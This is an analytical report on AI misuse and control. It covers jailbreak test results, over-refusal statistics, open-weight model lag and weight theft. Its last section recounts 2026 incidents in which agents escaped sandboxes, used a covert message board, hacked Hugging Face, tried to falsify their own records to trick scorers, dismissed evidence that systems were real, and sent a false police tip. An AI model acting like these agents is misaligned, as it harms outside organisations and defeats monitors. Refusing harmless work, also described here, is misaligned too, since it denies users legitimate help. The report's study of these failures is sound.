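The claim is plausible, since two companies already sell models that withstood everything in the test. But the researchers compared finished products and didn't add or remove one defence at a time, so their results don't show which defences made the difference. The best evidence that a weaker developer could catch up is xAI's progress on biology between two versions of Grok. Gleave attributes the weaker protection in other fields partly to the industry's early focus on biology. He also thinks dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless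 ones in biology than in chemistry.

Putting existing defences in place can still be slow. The strongest safeguards in the test took more than a year of repeated improvement, and a less careful developer starting now might release several models before its own safeguards were ready.

Strong safeguards also annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. SecureBio, a group that works on preventing biological disasters, regularly gives models 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November, when the figure jumped to 57%. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the model passed the question to a less capable one because it involved biology. A developer trying to win customers from Anthropic may not want to copy such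 strict safeguards.

Refusing anything close to a dangerous subject is even less practical in cybersecurity, because writing malicious software can look much like ordinary programming. AI companies earn much of their revenue from coding, so they can't easily refuse everything that looks suspicious.

Developers also disagree about which failures are serious. In Cognitive Revolution, Gleave describes reporting similar jailbreaks to two companies. One treated the problem as its highest priority, while the other said fixing it was not on its roadmap. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for a common severity rating that would reflect how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A shared rating would make a serious jailbreak harder to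 dismiss, though it wouldn't force anyone to fix it.

### Do other tests agree?

All four developers have released newer models since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, includes some of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It has tested 54 models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan collects some of its attacks through public contests, which have paid over $1 million in prizes.

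The last column of the table shows how many attempts would give at least an even chance of one success, assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological | Biological attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

OpenAI's models are again harder to break than Google's, but only by a factor of two to four. FAR.AI's much larger gap is consistent with this, because it tested older models and looked for a universal jailbreak, which is much harder to get than a single success. A model could occasionally give a harmful answer without any one attack working reliably on it. In real use, attempts also aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and the company may close his account.

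In Gray Swan's latest public contest, held in November, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest of the 24 models to break. This 38-fold difference suggests that the wide spread FAR.AI found was not specific to its test.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index that combines five evaluations to score 56 models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Refusals get more weight, but answers to harmless requests count too because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. This makes sense for a business choosing a model, but a model could rise in the ranking by becoming more helpful without becoming harder to misuse. The ranking therefore won't necessarily match one based on FAR.AI's costs.

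For open-weight models, the index is more realistic than a test of ordinary customer access, because Artificial Analysis runs them without outside filters, as an attacker who had downloaded one could. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services.

The tests disagree most about xAI. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from a company that sells security products, ranks Grok 4.7 High third for resistance to common jailbreaks, with a score of 93.3. Two Claude models rank higher, with 98.0 and 94.6. xAI says that in a biology test by the company LatchBio, Grok 4.6 was the best model at refusing disguised and hazardous tasks, and the only one to score above 50% both for refusing them and for completing routine biological work.

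These results are for later versions of Grok, which xAI may well have improved since July. Grok 4.5 was already hard to break on biology, so LatchBio's test covers xAI's strongest field. It will stay unclear whether xAI is still the weakest of the four until somebody repeats FAR.AI's test on a newer Grok.

Anthropic's good results are more consistent. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, an earlier study of ten commercial models, found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96% against Mistral Small. FAR.AI didn't test Mistral, so its results for four models probably understate how much closed models vary.

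All such rankings can go out of date even if no new model is released. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the same model's scores can change from one day to the next, apparently because developers keep adjusting the safeguards around it. If a developer strengthened its filters after a bad result, or loosened them after customers complained, a single test might miss the change.

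The layers of safeguards on a single model can also differ in strength. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused to help with evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI switched off its outer filters. With all the safeguards on, every version refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test even without the filters. Ordinary customers would never have noticed the flaw, but someone who stole the early version's weights could have exploited it.

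### Attackers who adapt, and accounts that get closed

FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to a model's answers, because running them at scale would have cost too much. Such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models within weeks, but he still considers this good news. He doubted for a decade that anyone could defend AI models against such attacks. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when somebody wants detailed help over a long conversation, because monitors have many chances to notice.

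How long an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, says one model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests but only ten minutes for other harmful ones. Developers have concentrated on a few of the worst dangers, so a model that fails to block other harmful requests won't necessarily help with a biological weapon.

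Even the companies with the strongest safeguards failed a more realistic test. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot produced a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). All four also refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the investigators got round these measures with common methods.

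GAO's results differ from those of FAR.AI's test, in which Claude and GPT had perfect records. GAO used older models, but that is probably not the main reason, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. GAO's investigators could keep adjusting their requests for hours, and they needed only one usable plan rather than a method that would work on three quarters of all requests. An attack plan can also be built from individually harmless-looking information about places and times. For terrorism on this scale, the difference between careful and careless developers may be smaller than FAR.AI's costs suggest.

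Companies can also watch what an account does over time, a defence that FAR.AI didn't measure. A random search would be hard to hide. FAR.AI screened each attack on 40 harmful requests, so it sent Gemini over 2,000 such requests for every universal jailbreak it found. An expert who needs only a few attempts would be much less conspicuous.

Monitoring detects some misuse, but bans can come too late. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The Next Web reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade. OpenAI banned the accounts involved, but experts who examined some of the conversations thought the information ChatGPT had already given was dangerously accurate.

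A banned user can also come back. Anthropic blocks accounts from China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has an account, because resellers make the ban easy to avoid. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make repeatedly opening accounts expensive without forcing customers to prove who they are. This would raise the cost of attacking a closed model but wouldn't affect attackers who run a model on their own machines.

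### Whether the weakest models can give serious help

A model with no safeguards is harmless if its advice is useless. Timm and colleagues checked that the harmful answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker more than a textbook or a search engine. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes the same gap between what biosecurity tests in general measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

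A jailbreak might also make a model less competent. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that accuracy could fall by as much as 92% when they jailbroke models that had been trained to refuse mathematics questions. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no such loss in newer, more capable models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on this loss for safety, which seems right because the most dangerous models lose the least competence.

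DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, may have weaker safeguards than any of the four models in FAR.AI's comparison. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI tested it in May 2026, low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field, including biology. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged, so an attack cost less than the $58 for Grok.

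Weakly guarded models can also be good at biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a small comparison using a harmless question about preparing samples for medical tests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. An expert molecular biologist scored the answers from two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, at 85% each, and Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The comparison used only one question and one judge, and summarising published research is much easier than making a weapon. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the models with the weakest safeguards are far behind in biological knowledge.

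Progress at the frontier could widen the gap again, though it doesn't always. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability from earlier models to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the leading models' biological abilities stopped improving for long, less careful developers would have time to catch up.

FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, even without removing the safeguards from the weights. Gleave expects that if all American developers adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Strengthening the safeguards on Grok and Gemini would still help against attackers who don't know about the open-weight models or can't use them. Against other attackers, it would help only for tasks that the open-weight models can't do.

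## Holders outside the developers

Others get hold of a frontier model when its developer publishes the weights, when somebody steals them, or when another company imitates the model by training on its outputs (distillation).

### How models spread

Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with a model's published weights, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that holders can often remove them easily. Licences don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

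A thief may get a much better model than a downloader can, perhaps one that the developer hasn't finished making safe.

Distillation requires a decent model to start from and a lot of computing power, so it adds a few new developers rather than thousands of private users. But if one of these developers publishes its model's weights, everyone gets the abilities it copied. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model to be "somewhat distilled" and probably less good in practice than on benchmarks.

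| Route | What the new holder gets | Safeguards that come with it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The whole model | Refusals, which the holder can remove | No |
| Theft | The whole model, possibly before its release | Refusals, which the holder can remove | Only by recovering every copy |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | None that the imitator doesn't want | No, though it can close accounts to prevent more copying |

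Safeguards on closed models may limit what an imitator can copy. In preliminary tests, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation is the reason. If closed models refuse to write attack code, an imitator has few examples to learn from.

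This would be a useful side effect of refusals, but developers can get round it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai made its GLM-5.3 model better at finding security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which doesn't require outputs from anyone else's model.

### Who runs open models

Nobody has a list of the holders outside the developers. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Half of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others, so a download could come from anyone from a hobbyist experimenting to a company running a model close to the frontier. Even exact download figures wouldn't give the number of holders, because one person may download the same file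 many times and another may copy it from a colleague.

Most of the known uses are harmless. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf, even without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has a reason to choose attractive examples, but most users are very probably doing harmless work such as writing code.

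Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, though they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models available then, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable models released since.

For deliberate misuse, however, rare exceptions matter more than the typical user, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to mention it in a developer survey. Suppose, with a number invented for illustration, that one holder in 100,000 would use a model to try to kill many people. Among 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one such person is about 1%. Among 100,000 it is 63%, and among a million it is practically certain, with about ten such people on average. Most of them would probably fail for lack of skill or materials. But the expected share of harmless users is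 99.999% in all three cases, so a high share is not enough to show that open release is safe.

### The case for publishing weights

On 24 July 2026, amid talk of an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published an open letter defending the models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not.

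Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let universities and small businesses use advanced AI without training it themselves or depending on one supplier. On safety, it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". With open weights, it adds, many researchers can look for faults, and defenders can use models as capable as the attackers' own.

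Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate the July 2026 break-in after closed models refused to help. Closed models had carried out the break-in, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. AISI uses open weights for some safety research that it could not do through an ordinary API.

The letter admits that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders benefit too. The Center for AI Safety replies that attackers generally have the advantage. AI might help to design a vaccine against an engineered disease, for example, but many people would die before it was ready. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who similarly says that a hospital can't adapt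 in the week it takes a ransomware gang to change its tactics.

Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open models, so the letter is partly a commercial argument. It is still convincing for the great majority of models, which add little to what an attacker could already do. It is much weaker for the first open model with some dangerous ability, because whoever releases it makes the decision for everybody. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose requiring developers to demonstrate more safety before releasing more capable models, which would preserve most of the benefits the letter describes.

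A national ban would be less targeted. Mozilla says the US government debated one and decided against it. Even under a ban, people abroad could have kept downloading the models, and so could Americans willing to break the law.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open models by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each one's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

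Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For hacking alone, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October with a newer model.

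| Source of the estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Average of the best | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The choice of test explains some of the differences. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. All these comparisons also count from a closed model's release. Its developer may have had it for some time before then, so open models are probably further behind what the leading companies use internally.

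It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so that lag has narrowed. But on the general index that Raschka used, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days at its release.

The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. This is what thezvi means by writing that open models are fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. During that lag, the task length for the best closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, they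 could handle tasks about three times as long.

### What the delay is worth

A lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it only delays the attacks if nobody builds defences. Suppose careless holders get a dangerous ability L months after careful developers do, and defenders need D months from when the careful developers reach it to protect people against it. If D is larger than L, the careless holders have D − L months to attack before the defences are ready. With a lag of five months, defences that take a year would leave them seven months to attack, while defences that take four months would be ready in time.

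Anthropic tried to use this time. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks unaided. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

By late September, an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had similar skills. Z.ai had shown some caution, and Axios reported in August that only selected security partners were getting access. But when Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but CAISI, which has no such interest, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

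Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and the fix can help attackers in the meantime. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a repair before the updated browser reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with this model doesn't need to discover a new flaw if they act before the update arrives. Software companies could reduce this risk by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

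A lag of a few months might be enough to repair a browser, but probably not to protect a hospital's old computers, and certainly not to prepare a country for an engineered pandemic. It could therefore prevent much of the harm from hacking but hardly any of the harm from biological weapons.

Without better defences, the lag helps only against a takeover by the first very capable system, because someone running a model six months behind the best is unlikely to create that system first.

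### What it takes to run many agents

The best open models are too large for a home computer. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

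People with less hardware can run smaller models, but these are less capable. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Home users therefore lag further behind than well-equipped companies, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

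Holders can also rent computing power, which makes a small number of attempts cheap. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt cost roughly $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the other two, and Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its prices in August. Somebody with $10,000 could have paid for more than 200 long attempts with GLM-5.2.

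The cost of computing does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker who needs to succeed only once can afford enough of it. It does more to prevent accidents, because a private user with $10,000 can run a model far less than a leading developer can, which leaves fewer chances for an accident.

Together, users of open models could still account for a great deal of AI use. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, according to Mozilla. This overstates open models' share of all AI use, because much of the largest closed developers' business doesn't go through OpenRouter.

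When a company hosts a model for customers, the company is the holder, and it is often large. Governments can find hosts much more easily than private users, and hosts can add their own filters and close accounts. Rules for hosts could therefore reduce the risk of accidents on a large scale, though a determined attacker would avoid those rules by renting bare machines or buying their own.

### Whether developers can keep their weights

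The research organisation RAND grades protection against the theft of weights from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs.

By August 2025, four AI companies had begun to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman (2025) compared the four companies' claims that month in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Stein-Perlman runs a scorecard of AI companies and criticizes most of them.

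| Company | Its claim in August 2025 | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised crime and corporate spies, but not some insiders | Adequate if true, but the exception is dubious |
| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, with no attackers named | Probably slightly above level 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Had reached level 2 | Believable, but too low |
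| xAI | Could stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible |

The companies' security has probably changed since then. Anthropic's exception, added shortly before the company had to meet its own standard, covered insiders who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. The exception also matters for outside attackers, because a hacker who takes over such an employee's account can do whatever the employee could.

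None of the four companies claimed to be able to stop a state. Only Anthropic said it intended to be able to, in a set of safety levels it has since replaced. Stein-Perlman thought none of the companies was on track to have such protection by the time AI could greatly speed up AI research.

A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, which would add one holder instead of thousands. But that holder would have enough computing power to run a great many agents. The weights could also spread further if the state sold them or stored them badly.

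The threat of theft also makes it harder for a careful developer to slow down. If a model can speed up AI research, a rival that steals it as soon as it exists may overtake the developer while the developer spends six months making it safe. Strong security would remove this worry, but it is expensive and slows research. Stein-Perlman argues that even a company that puts safety first shouldn't adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would then get ahead. When the least careful developers are close behind, they can therefore discourage the others from adopting strong security, which leaves the others' weights easier to steal.

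## How autonomous agents are run, and what went wrong in 2026

The best-documented AI accidents of 2026 happened at leading developers, whose agents broke into other organisations' computers while trying to pass tests. The accidents did not involve stolen or downloaded weights. None came close to catastrophe, but they are the best evidence so far of how a loss of control might begin. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have published detailed accounts, also have the two highest grades in the AI Safety Index.

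### How developers run their agents

Developers launch very large numbers of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands in one set of experiments that it started in July. When Anthropic searched for agents that had reached the internet without permission, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. No staff could read that many, so developers rely on software to watch their agents.

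An agent that writes code or takes a hacking test needs a computer to work on, and developers usually give it a sandbox with little or no internet access. Complete isolation is inconvenient because programs often need to download other programs. OpenAI therefore connected its sandboxes, which had no direct internet access, to an internal server that fetched software from the internet and passed it on.

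Hacking tests also run with weaker safeguards than customers get, because a filter that blocks hacking would keep testers from measuring the most a model could do. This is reasonable as long as the model cannot escape the sandbox.

Both companies already had monitors for their agents, including some that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company ran such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. Anthropic had much the same gap. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

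The model that did most of the damage in July was a research model that only a small number of OpenAI employees used. OpenAI never meant to release it, so checks before a public release would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, at which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. Anthropic puts its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or has software check their actions, and it automatically reviews changes to the code that runs its infrastructure.

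### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test behind the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw is useless to an attacker. OpenAI found afterwards that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

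OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone, so they should not have been able to discuss anything. But on 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the software server asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

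OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of that response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

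The next day, an agent with an impossible task started a new board by a different method. Over the following five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by deliberately ending their runs to gather information for the rest.

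*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some of them had read the ExploitGym paper online and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag. The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to trick the scorer or falsify the records of their own actions, although OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. METR found small trial falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

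The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They found 14 users' login credentials already exposed on the internet and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of linked computers. About 700 agents took part, according to METR. OpenAI's own report gave no figure, but the company told reporters that METR's was accurate (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

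Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped over similar doubts, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. The refusals suggest that safety training had some effect, but they didn't protect Hugging Face. As in the unilateralist's curse, one agent willing to share the stolen credentials was enough to give all the others access.

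Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion only on 20 July, after its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network, where they took full control of a research cluster and set off an alert on 19 July. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI already had tools that would probably have prevented the attack. It estimates that its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is for the system it had by late August, after it had studied the attack, so it may be somewhat optimistic. In a separate experiment, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary customers get could make it over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems.

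METR's investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did. It can't support OpenAI's account of why the safeguards failed, because METR didn't have permission to examine that. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, and could remove anything that wasn't already public. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable. METR also admits that some of its decisions in drafting the report were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

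### Anthropic's agents, and other companies'

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August, among transcripts the first search had missed.

All four cases had the same basic cause. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the tests connected to the internet. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access but didn't specify where it was allowed to look for the flag.

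| Claude model | What it did | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems | It tried to abandon the task and couldn't |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs and took data | The company had the same name as the fictional target |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's database | It explained away signs that the internet was real |
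| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped | It couldn't reach its intended target |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most serious of these. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

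In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the task, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

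Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Even the research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

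The biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's safeguards, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. That monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour. The transcript monitor's failure is a reason not to rely too much on monitors that read a model's reasoning, which are also a large part of OpenAI's response.

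In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a hacking test. A secure sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

Anthropic disclosed in October that it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form to report having seen somebody who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. In other cases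 Anthropic disclosed, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that people normally pay for.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies.

### How the companies responded

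Both companies told the public within days of understanding what had happened, except for Anthropic's fourth incident. They took much longer to notice the incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
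| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |

OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in, while Anthropic took months to find most of its incidents. But OpenAI had a much larger attack to notice, and the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

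Besides pausing reinforcement learning, OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym tests, then stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its weights. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it first found signs of internet access. It later paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, though most of it had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies are slowing or delaying some work but that neither is stopping.

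After the October disclosure, Anthropic turned off internet access for all internal tests until it confirms that its monitors "reliably catch behaviors like these". OpenAI now trains its models offline, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

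A fast halt system is useful only if somebody uses it, and in June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but chose not to. It may therefore matter more that, under another of OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to high-level access across several clusters, so a pause within half an hour would have been soon enough. Anthropic's new monitor for tests is faster still, because it blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

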